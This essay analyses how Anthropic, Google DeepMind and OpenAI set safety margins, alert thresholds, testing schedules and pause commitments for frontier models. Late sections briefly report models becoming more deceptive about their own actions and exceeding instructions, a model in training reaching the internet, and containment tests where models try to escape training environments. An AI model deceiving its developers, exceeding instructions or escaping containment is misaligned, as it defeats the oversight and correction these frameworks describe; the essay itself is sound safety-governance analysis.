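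Anthropic's most important admission here was that its techniques could not confidently predict a buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The company is now less sure about the smoothness. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale as one limit of its case about misaligned models.

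The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect in the same month as the review and no longer contained the 6x buffer. Anthropic later explained in its changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needs, though it still called such a prediction a goal. In the meantime, it would match the effort it expected from attackers and estimate informally how further scaling would affect its results.

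Anthropic also lengthened the time between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. If effective compute grows 15x a year, the extra three months use up about 2x of margin. Poor elicitation can use up more, since AISI estimates that good techniques are worth 5x to 20x, and Anthropic had just found that some of its tests lacked basic ones. So testing less often in order to test better may well have been worthwhile. But the same revision removed the numerical margin meant to cover the extra growth.

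In the revision, Anthropic also decided that the self-replication abilities in its first policy did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and it turned that threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. This judgement about the danger may have been correct, but the change means that nobody will learn whether the original alert was 6x below the original threshold.

### Asking the developer to prove that a model is safe

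Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force when the company launched Claude Opus 4. It required a full assessment when a model's performance on automated tests in risky subjects rose by the equivalent of 4x effective compute, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. A designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could also order one.

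Anthropic counted the second kind of progress in calendar time because it had no metric for it, but months are a poor measure of gains that arrive unevenly. Epoch AI estimated the gain from the first reasoning training at roughly 10x. If a company discovered something similar a month after an assessment, the calendar rule would allow it another five months before the next one. The 4x rule might trigger an assessment sooner, but Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, and reasoning training comes later.

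Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It defined "widely accessible" techniques as those a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. The company included some headroom in case someone stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products in the following months. It gave no figure for the headroom and said estimating these effects was very difficult.

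A reader can still work out the minimum headroom. A model may grow 4x before the next assessment, and Anthropic hoped to finish each assessment within about a month. At 15x a year, a month of continued training adds another 1.25x, for a total of 5x without any allowance for the elicitation gap or for gains after release. The headroom therefore had to be nearly as large as the old buffer just to cover the assessment schedule.

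Testers also had to forecast how much the scores would rise with further training and elicitation before the next round. These forecasts had replaced the buffer, but Anthropic called them informal in a footnote and said it aimed to improve them until it could rely on them for judgements about risk.

Version 2.2 set a rule about the burden of proof instead of a distance. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This rule led to the decision on Claude Opus 4. Its advantage is that a developer can apply it without knowing how large the buffer is, but it takes effect only when the developer stops being sure, which may be too late to start building safeguards. Anthropic had some discretion to act sooner. If a model was barely below the threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x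 until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They would normally ask outside experts for comments to improve later assessments. They would probably ask for comments before deciding only if the stakes were high.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

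### Reports every three to six months

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has neither a buffer nor a fixed set of tests. The company writes that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, which safeguards are in place, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

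Several provisions determine how up to date that picture is. A report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so its contents can be seven months old by the time the next one appears. At 15x a year, effective compute grows almost 5x in that time. Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If such a model is used only internally and might pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated research, the company has 30 days to publish. But the 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model meets this description, and the policy doesn't quantify "significantly", so a delay in noticing the change would also delay the analysis.

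The third version also changed what Anthropic commits to do after a warning. Anthropic had promised to put adequate safeguards in place or stop, whatever its competitors did. It now separates the measures it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

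That argument is about competition, but it also affects the margin. If a developer may carry on after the alert, its margin must also cover its response time, which raised the required margin from about 15x to about 57x in the earlier worked example. So Anthropic's plan now needs a larger margin than its first version did, but it no longer specifies one.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that case, it will match their precautions or wait until it can. Both promises depend on what Anthropic can find out about other companies, and it concedes that it will often lack this information.

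The company can also delay voluntarily. In November 2026 it raised the safety standard it must meet before training its next model and moved the start of training from November to January, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted this. Growth of 15x a year amounts to about 1.4x over a six-week delay.

GovAI compares version 3.0 with Anthropic's earlier policies, which promised a pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Such a promise can make a company reluctant to declare that a threshold has been reached. The new policy weakens that incentive because a declaration now has milder consequences for the company. The likely result is earlier and more candid warnings with a less certain response. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether late, guarded warnings or uncertain responses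 are the bigger problem.

### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

The clearest threshold in version 3.4 concerns the speed of AI research. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects twice the usual rate of progress, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows 9x in a normal year and 81x in a year at twice the rate.

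Such a change would shorten the time that every other margin provides. A 6x buffer lasts almost ten months at 9x a year and a little under five months at 81x. A developer would most want advance warning of this threshold, yet Anthropic has no earlier alert for it. Its policy says only that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. The company has rewritten the definition twice, in April and July, and says it has proven difficult to put into practice.

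In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), a newsletter article, quotes the announcement from an amended prospectus filed on November 10. Anthropic based the finding on the models it expected to build and on how fast its work was advancing, not on anything it had seen in its existing models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold.

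The two statements are compatible, and the announcement shows why the word "expects" is useful in a threshold. It allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast without waiting for a model that had unmistakably crossed the threshold. It is less clear whether the forecast came early, because METR, as described above, thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the early-warning threshold for automated research.

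UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report on an earlier version of the prospectus, in which Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always identified a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so in time in future. Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning about the future proves little, but the admission about the past is more informative. According to the same report, Anthropic was considering updating its policy to keep humans in control of how it develops new models.

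Anthropic must commission a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic has declared the threshold met but has not named a model that crosses it, so the requirement, read literally, might not yet apply.

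The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also ask for a review, and outsiders sometimes examine the reports, as METR did in November. The rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict, since a reviewing organisation may not have a financial stake in Anthropic and the trust has to approve the choice. But the reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, when the chief executive has already approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the review before the board sees the report. It also commissions an outside check of its compliance about once a year, but that check covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its judgements about risk were right.

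### Google DeepMind's unnumbered buffer

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, also uses the figure 6x, but as the interval between tests. The company aimed to evaluate its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It promised an adequate safety buffer to cover the gap between rounds of testing but didn't say how large the buffer would be.

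If tests are 6x apart, the buffer must be larger than 6x to cover anything beyond the gap between tests. A model that fell just short of an alert set at Anthropic's distance could be at the threshold by the next test. The three-month rule would usually prevent this, except in a large new training run.

The second version, published in February 2025, dropped both numbers. Google DeepMind instead defined an alert threshold as a score indicating that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. This is the right definition because it ties the alert to the interval between tests. The company would regularly test its strongest models and any model that looked like an exceptional improvement. If the rate of progress suggested that the buffer was no longer adequate, it would test more often or move the alert.

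Of the plans discussed here, Google DeepMind's has the best answer to when a developer should revise its buffer, because it ties revisions to the pace of progress. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company is keeping this promise, because they don't know how large the buffer was to begin with or what rate of progress would make it inadequate. Version 3.1 still refers to a safety buffer without giving a number.

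Google may eventually be able to measure a margin. Its models set off alerts for hacking and weapons in 2025. If a later model reaches the critical level in either domain, the company could estimate how much effective compute separated that model from the one that set off the alert, and publish the result. This would be one measurement in one domain, made after the fact, but no developer has published even that.

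### OpenAI's changing triggers

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, of December 2023, set the shortest interval between evaluations of any of these plans. OpenAI said it would run evaluations as often as needed to catch any significant change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. If effective compute grows 15x a year, it doubles about every three months. OpenAI also planned to forecast risks to allow time to prepare safeguards, but it did not say how far an alert would be from a threshold.

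The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework does not include the doubling rule. OpenAI now applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold not covered by its existing safeguards. This includes powerful agents that only its own staff use. OpenAI sets "indicator" scores for the tests in advance to show when a model may have reached a threshold.

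Google DeepMind's early alert is meant to trigger while a model is still approaching the critical level, whereas an indicator like OpenAI's triggers when the model may already have reached it. OpenAI's public warnings before ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex suggest that its staff were also making forecasts outside the formal test, but it gave no such warning before the alarm over Astra.

The trigger in the 2025 framework may also miss research prototypes that OpenAI never means to release, because they may not count as deployments. Such a prototype carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and this gap may help explain why OpenAI published no rating for that prototype.

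In August 2026, after that attack and the alarm over Astra, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, The Next Web reported. By November, OpenAI was describing a new procedure with separate stages for research, use by its own staff, and release. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. At each stage, the company assesses whether its combined safeguards are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It also tests containment by having its strongest models try to escape from the training environment. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

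These reviews close part of the gap, because they begin before anyone outside the research team uses a model. They also depend less on predicting when a model will cross a threshold, since the company is judging its safeguards against a model it already has. But a model can improve a great deal within one stage, and a review held when the model leaves research cannot protect the research that came before. To protect that research, OpenAI has to know roughly how capable a model will become before training it.

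Around the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies across the industry should have to show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed an agreed level of capability. They would base these levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and other evaluations. For the first limit, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

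Perplexity is closely related to the loss that Anthropic proposed to track in 2023:

perplexity = e^loss

The two therefore share a weakness. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A gain like the one from the first reasoning training could use up a 6x buffer without changing the measured value. Pachocki also concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI published the record of its own models, but nobody outside can verify the values because it calculated them with internal code. A common unit would still help companies and regulators say how far a large pretraining run is from an agreed limit. The other evaluations would have to cover everything done to the model after pretraining.

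### What regulators and outside assessors ask for

GovAI notes that the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York build on company frameworks. Regulators now have some influence over what the frameworks contain, and the EU's wording comes closest to a rule about margins.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, a company must define in advance what level of risk it will accept, and include a safety margin when it applies that definition. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. Its examples of what to allow for include improvements made after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out what a model can do, people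 getting round the safeguards, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.

These examples cover most of the terms needed to calculate the required margin, so a company that followed the Code carefully would have to consider the right factors. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. The example about past accuracy may be the most useful, because it gives the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules, a reason to ask for a company's old forecasts and compare them with what happened.

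In late 2025, SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capability at which they would pause development.

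The first of those omissions makes it impossible to tell whether any buffer is large enough, because that depends on how often the developer is willing to detect a dangerous capability late. The scores measure only what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it has published. Since the scoring, Anthropic has replaced its policy and OpenAI has begun replacing its own.

### Questions to put to a plan

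- **Is there a stated buffer, and in what unit?** A number in effective compute is best for growth between tests, with a conversion into months for the response. "Adequate" or "sufficient" is not a number.
- **Where does the number come from?** The developer should show how scores on its test rose across several earlier models, and how it got from there to the alert. A buffer that is merely larger than the test interval leaves out everything else.
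- **What starts a new test?** The plan should have a trigger for gains from reinforcement learning and new scaffolds, and should cover research models that the company will never release.
- **When does the developer revise the buffer?** Faster progress should be enough of a reason. The plan should say what rate of progress the present buffer assumes.
- **Does an outsider check the margin, and when?** A review that ends after the company has made its decision can improve only the next one.

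The table sets out how five published plans answer these questions.

| | Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Anthropic 2.2 (2025) | Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | Google DeepMind 2.0 (2025) | OpenAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated buffer | 6x effective compute | "Headroom", no number | None | "Safety buffer", no number | None |
| Basis for it | Larger than the 4x test interval | Informal forecasts | A written argument in each report | Not published | Not published |
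| What starts a new test | 4x effective compute, or three months | 4x effective compute, or six months of enhancements | A report every three to six months, sooner for a much stronger model | Regular tests, and any exceptional improvement | A deployment that might reach a new threshold |
| When the developer revises it | After an alert proves too cautious, or a model overshoots | New forecast at each full assessment | No buffer to revise; new risk analysis in each report | When progress makes the buffer inadequate | No buffer to revise; rewrite of the plan announced August 2026 |
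| Outside check | Audits suggested for later levels only | Expert comments, usually after the decision | Full review if a highly capable model's report is heavily redacted, or if the trust asks | Through the EU Code | Through the EU Code, and outside testing at OpenAI's discretion |

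## What a developer can do when the margin is too small or unknown

A developer that cannot quantify its safety buffer can still reduce the margin it needs. The earlier example, which assumed quarterly tests and six months to get the safeguards working, needed a margin of about 57x. The table shows how much each change would lower that figure.

| Change | Required margin |
|---|---|
| None | 57x |
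| Test every month | 36x |
| Outside evaluators find the factor of 2 that the developer's testers missed | 29x |
| Get safeguards working in two months instead of six | 23x |
| Stop training at the alert | 15x |
| Stop training at the alert and test every month | 9x |

Even the last figure is larger than the 6x buffer Anthropic aimed for in 2023.

### Testing more often and alerting earlier

Testing every month instead of every three months removes two months of growth between tests, a factor of about 1.6. If hurried testers underestimate the model's ability by an additional factor of 1.6, the developer gains nothing. Anthropic lengthened its own testing interval in 2024 with this problem in mind.

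Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), Google checks after each round of post-training whether the new model is materially stronger than the last one it fully assessed. It mostly uses general benchmarks, and it may add light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It runs a full assessment only if the gain could undermine the argument that the model's risks are acceptable. These checks take little enough effort to run often, but they would miss a narrow gain in a skill that the light tests leave out.

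Running tests more often also cannot reveal a problem that none of them covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. When a limited number of staff began using it, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and began monitoring whole runs before it restored limited access.

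A developer can set the alert lower, which enlarges the buffer without changing the required margin. At growth of 15x a year, an alert set 4x lower goes off about six months sooner. Stopping training at that point would delay a model that is probably harmless by six months, while starting work on safeguards would mean paying some engineers earlier than necessary. A plan can therefore have two alerts, an early one that starts work on safeguards and a later one that stops training.

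Google's tracked capability levels, new in version 3.1, do part of this. They are set below its critical levels, at the point where Google expects a model could cause "significant" rather than "severe" harm. A model that reaches a tracked level needs a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards. Google has set two so far, one for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and one for models that can understand their situation and get round basic oversight. It has not set one for hacking, where the published warning times have been shortest.

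*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the new levels but finds them vague. Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice, or make clear which tests would show that a model had reached the oversight level. Until Google defines the levels better, nobody can tell how much effective compute separates a tracked level from a critical one, or how much extra warning the tracked level gives. Google also requires the deployment safeguards for these levels only for release and, in some cases, for risky internal use. Training may continue while Google responds, so the response time still uses up margin.

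### Stopping at the alert

Stopping has the largest effect of any single change in the table, but the developer loses time against competitors. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying its partners with existing models during one. A financial commitment like this is useful to look for in a plan, because a company that depends on revenue from its next model is unlikely to stop.

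OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training reached the internet on September 20, 2026. Its summer security work had already caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI complains that it accepted these setbacks without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It wants common rules so that more careful companies are not at a disadvantage, but it has not said who would enforce them.

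Deciding to stop a model, and holding to that decision, is harder than carrying it out. OpenAI's "Control Room" can cut off further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Barnett and Thiergart, warns of strong economic and political incentives to find quick, incomplete fixes once an evaluation sets off an alarm. Companies may also argue that the science of testing is too young to justify a halt. Anthropic's 2023 rule guarded against this by forbidding training to resume near a threshold until the company had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place.

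An 11-day pause covers a six-month response only if the developer has already done nearly all the work.

### Building the safeguards before any alert

Suppose an alert sounds when a model is two months from the threshold, and the safeguards take six months to build. If training continues and nobody has started on the safeguards, they will be ready four months after the model reaches the threshold. At a growth rate of 15x a year, the model will by then be about 2.5x past it. The table compares this with the case of a developer that did some of the work in advance, and shows what happens if progress is twice as fast as expected, so that the two months shrink to one.

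| Work done before the alert | Safeguards ready | At the expected pace | At twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months after the alert | 4 months late | 5 months late |
| Four months' worth | 2 months after | Just in time | 1 month late |
| Five months' worth | 1 month after | 1 month early | Just in time |

Starting work on safeguards early also shortens a pause. If the safeguards take six months to build, a developer that hasn't started when the alert comes has to pause for six months, while one with a month's work left pauses for a month. A promise to pause is much easier to believe when the pause would be short.

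To finish four months of work before the alert, the developer has to start when the model is still 3.9x below the threshold. The developer has to either rely on a forecast, with the uncertainty described earlier, or start without one.

Engineers can only confirm that a filter or a sandbox holds by testing it on the new model, so some of the work has to wait for that model. Google says it may also wait to choose specific measures until a model reaches the capability level in question, because it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier. That is reasonable if the danger is hard to foresee, but the response time then has to include designing the safeguards.

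Preparing safeguards in advance also fails when nobody knows how to build them. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic has responded with a published roadmap that includes "moonshot" research into information security. The company publicly grades its own progress, but the goals are not binding, and missing one does not oblige it to stop anything.

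### When nobody can rule the danger out

Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated a threshold as reached because they could no longer rule it out. A developer can take this approach without knowing its buffer, but it works only if the safeguards are nearly ready by that point.

The rule deliberately produces false alarms. Suppose p is the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, C is the cost of safeguards on a harmless model, and L is the net loss that they would prevent on a dangerous one. Acting is worthwhile when

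p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If L is nine times C, the developer should act whenever the chance that a model is over the threshold exceeds 10 percent. If five models each have a 20 percent chance, it should act on all five, even though it should expect about four of them to be under the threshold.

C can be larger than it looks. Filters block some legitimate biologists and security researchers, and tighter security slows everyone. After OpenAI raised its alarm over Astra, it moved safety and alignment research to the newly secured systems first, because that research had stopped along with everything else. The alarm turned out to be justified, but a false one would have delayed the same work.

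False alarms also weaken the case for others to act. A more cautious developer acts on weaker evidence, so it can prove less at that point. As described earlier, Anthropic's precaution over weapons left it with a weak external case. Under the inequality, a 20 percent chance can be enough for a company that puts a high value on L, but far too little for a rival that thinks L is small and would lose sales. A government that has to defend a rule against an objecting company will probably want even stronger evidence.

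A developer could reduce this problem by publishing its estimate of p when it raises the alarm, naming the test that would settle the question, and reporting the result even if it is embarrassing. Companies could also agree in advance on the probability at which they would all act. The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed would apply without anyone first having to prove the model dangerous.

### A written case before training continues

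Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

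A safety case arguing that the model cannot do anything dangerous does not help with the margin, because it needs the same tests and the same buffer as before. Barnett and Thiergart point out that safety cases often rest on this argument. The distance to the threshold matters much less if the case instead argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because the developer contains and monitors it.

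OpenAI's guidelines mostly take the second approach. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend using partly trained models to attack the company's own test environments and find the gaps. This tests the safeguards against the model they have to contain, which is more informative than a benchmark score. But training continues after the test, so the developer still needs a limit on how much further the model may improve before someone repeats the attack.

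The guidelines are also meant to make it harder for a company to find reasons not to stop a run. Several senior people would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT之家). The research leaders in charge would answer for the case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

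However, all these reviewers work for the company, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so pretraining, internal use and release need separate arguments. By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

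The same post discusses OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra that had become more deceptive about its own actions and more willing to exceed its instructions. The decision shows that the company will hold back a finished model because of bad test results, but it is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would stop a training run before it had a bad result. OpenAI also hopes to train later models from the same base, so it kept most of its investment despite withholding the model.

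### Outside evaluators with inside access

Outside evaluators can shrink the elicitation gap. Those who work inside the company can also see models that it uses only internally, and can report an alarming result before the company has decided what it means for the launch date. That could shorten the time the company spends deciding whether to respond.

Barnett and Thiergart recommend giving outside auditors the same access as the developer's own staff, including the raw model, versions trained not to refuse, fine-tuning and the best scaffolds. They suggest that the auditors test first and the developer second, and that the auditors then review the developer's work and follow up. The order matters because a reviewer who starts from the company's report tends to check the same things the company did.

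The published plans offer much less. Google says it may involve external experts "as needed", but doesn't say when they would come in or what they would see. Anthropic's external reviewers usually start from a Risk Report that the company has already approved. METR came closer when it spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, despite the redactions.

Access of this kind adds security risk, because every additional person who can fine-tune a model without safeguards is another possible route to theft. A company will also worry about its trade secrets. Evaluators who depend on the company for access may hesitate to publish findings that would end it. To be useful for early warning, the arrangement should let evaluators choose which models to test and specify who hears about a bad result besides the company's executives. Even then, Barnett and Thiergart say, audits don't remove the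 basic limits of testing.

### After an overshoot

If a model had passed the next threshold during training, Anthropic's 2023 policy was to lock down the weights and have a group of senior staff decide whether to delete them. After a detailed post-mortem, the company would change the policy to make a repeat less likely, for example by testing more often.

These measures don't reduce the required margin, but they limit how long a dangerous model stays exposed. Locked weights can still be stolen. Deleting the weights removes that risk permanently if no copies exist, but the developer loses the money it spent on training and the chance to measure how far past the threshold the model was, which would help correct the next buffer.

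Anthropic gave no criterion for deletion, so the group would have had to invent one during an emergency, with a very expensive model at stake. A developer could instead name in advance the dangers for which it would delete a model unless the group found a reason to keep it.

Deletion may also come too late if the model has already written training data or graded other models' answers, because its influence survives in that data and those models. In its guidelines, OpenAI therefore asks developers to keep records that make every such use of a misaligned model easy to trace. The procedure begins only when somebody notices the overshoot, so it cannot help if the tests missed the capability.

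### Should developers give up on if-then commitments?

Critics can argue that these remedies don't fix if-then commitments, which are wrong in principle because they let training continue until a test gives a reason to stop. If tests are as limited as Barnett and Thiergart argue, a developer learns little when its tests find nothing alarming, yet its plan lets training continue. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can at best mark the latest point at which a developer must act, and they warn that policy built on evaluations may give a false sense of security.

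Critics also doubt that developers will keep their commitments if a warning does come. SaferAI found that almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept, which leaves each company free to decide afterwards that a result is tolerable. Companies can also rewrite their commitments. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 rewrite of that policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

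Defenders of the commitments can reply that a conditional promise was possible when an unconditional halt was not. Anthropic's first policy included a pause and the conditions for ending it, which is more than a general call to stop provides. The policy also led to working weapons filters, and regulators have since built on similar frameworks. Defenders also point out that a developer can allow for unreliable tests by setting its alert conservatively.

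The last reply is the weakest. A conservative alert needs an estimate of how wrong the tests might be, and Anthropic gave up its 6x figure because it could not support one. The argument from results is better because the filters exist, but they protect against people with modest resources. For protection against states, Anthropic has replaced a promise to pause with one that depends partly on its competitors. It is harder to judge whether the frameworks sped up regulation or gave governments a reason to wait. Anthropic says that government action has been slow, but nobody can know what would have happened without the frameworks.

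The critics' argument also has a gap, because their own remedy is a stricter if-then commitment. Barnett and Thiergart want "conservative red lines" that halt development when an evaluation triggers them, until the developer can make a more principled case for safety, with trusted outsiders able to verify compliance. They concede that nobody knows exactly how conservative the lines must be, and they say they have no adequate replacement for the present approach. Governments could instead cap training compute regardless of test results. Outsiders could check a cap more easily than a claim about ability, but someone would still have to choose the number without knowing where the danger begins, and better methods would keep making it out of date.

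Barnett and Thiergart's objection applies more to some dangers than others. They accept that tests could in principle determine whether people can misuse an existing model, if the testers are better than the attackers and the weights are secure. An if-then commitment is therefore a reasonable tool against misuse, even with little advance warning. It is a poor tool for a model that might act against its developer during training or internal use, so the developer should have containment and monitoring in place before the training run starts, regardless of the previous model's test scores.
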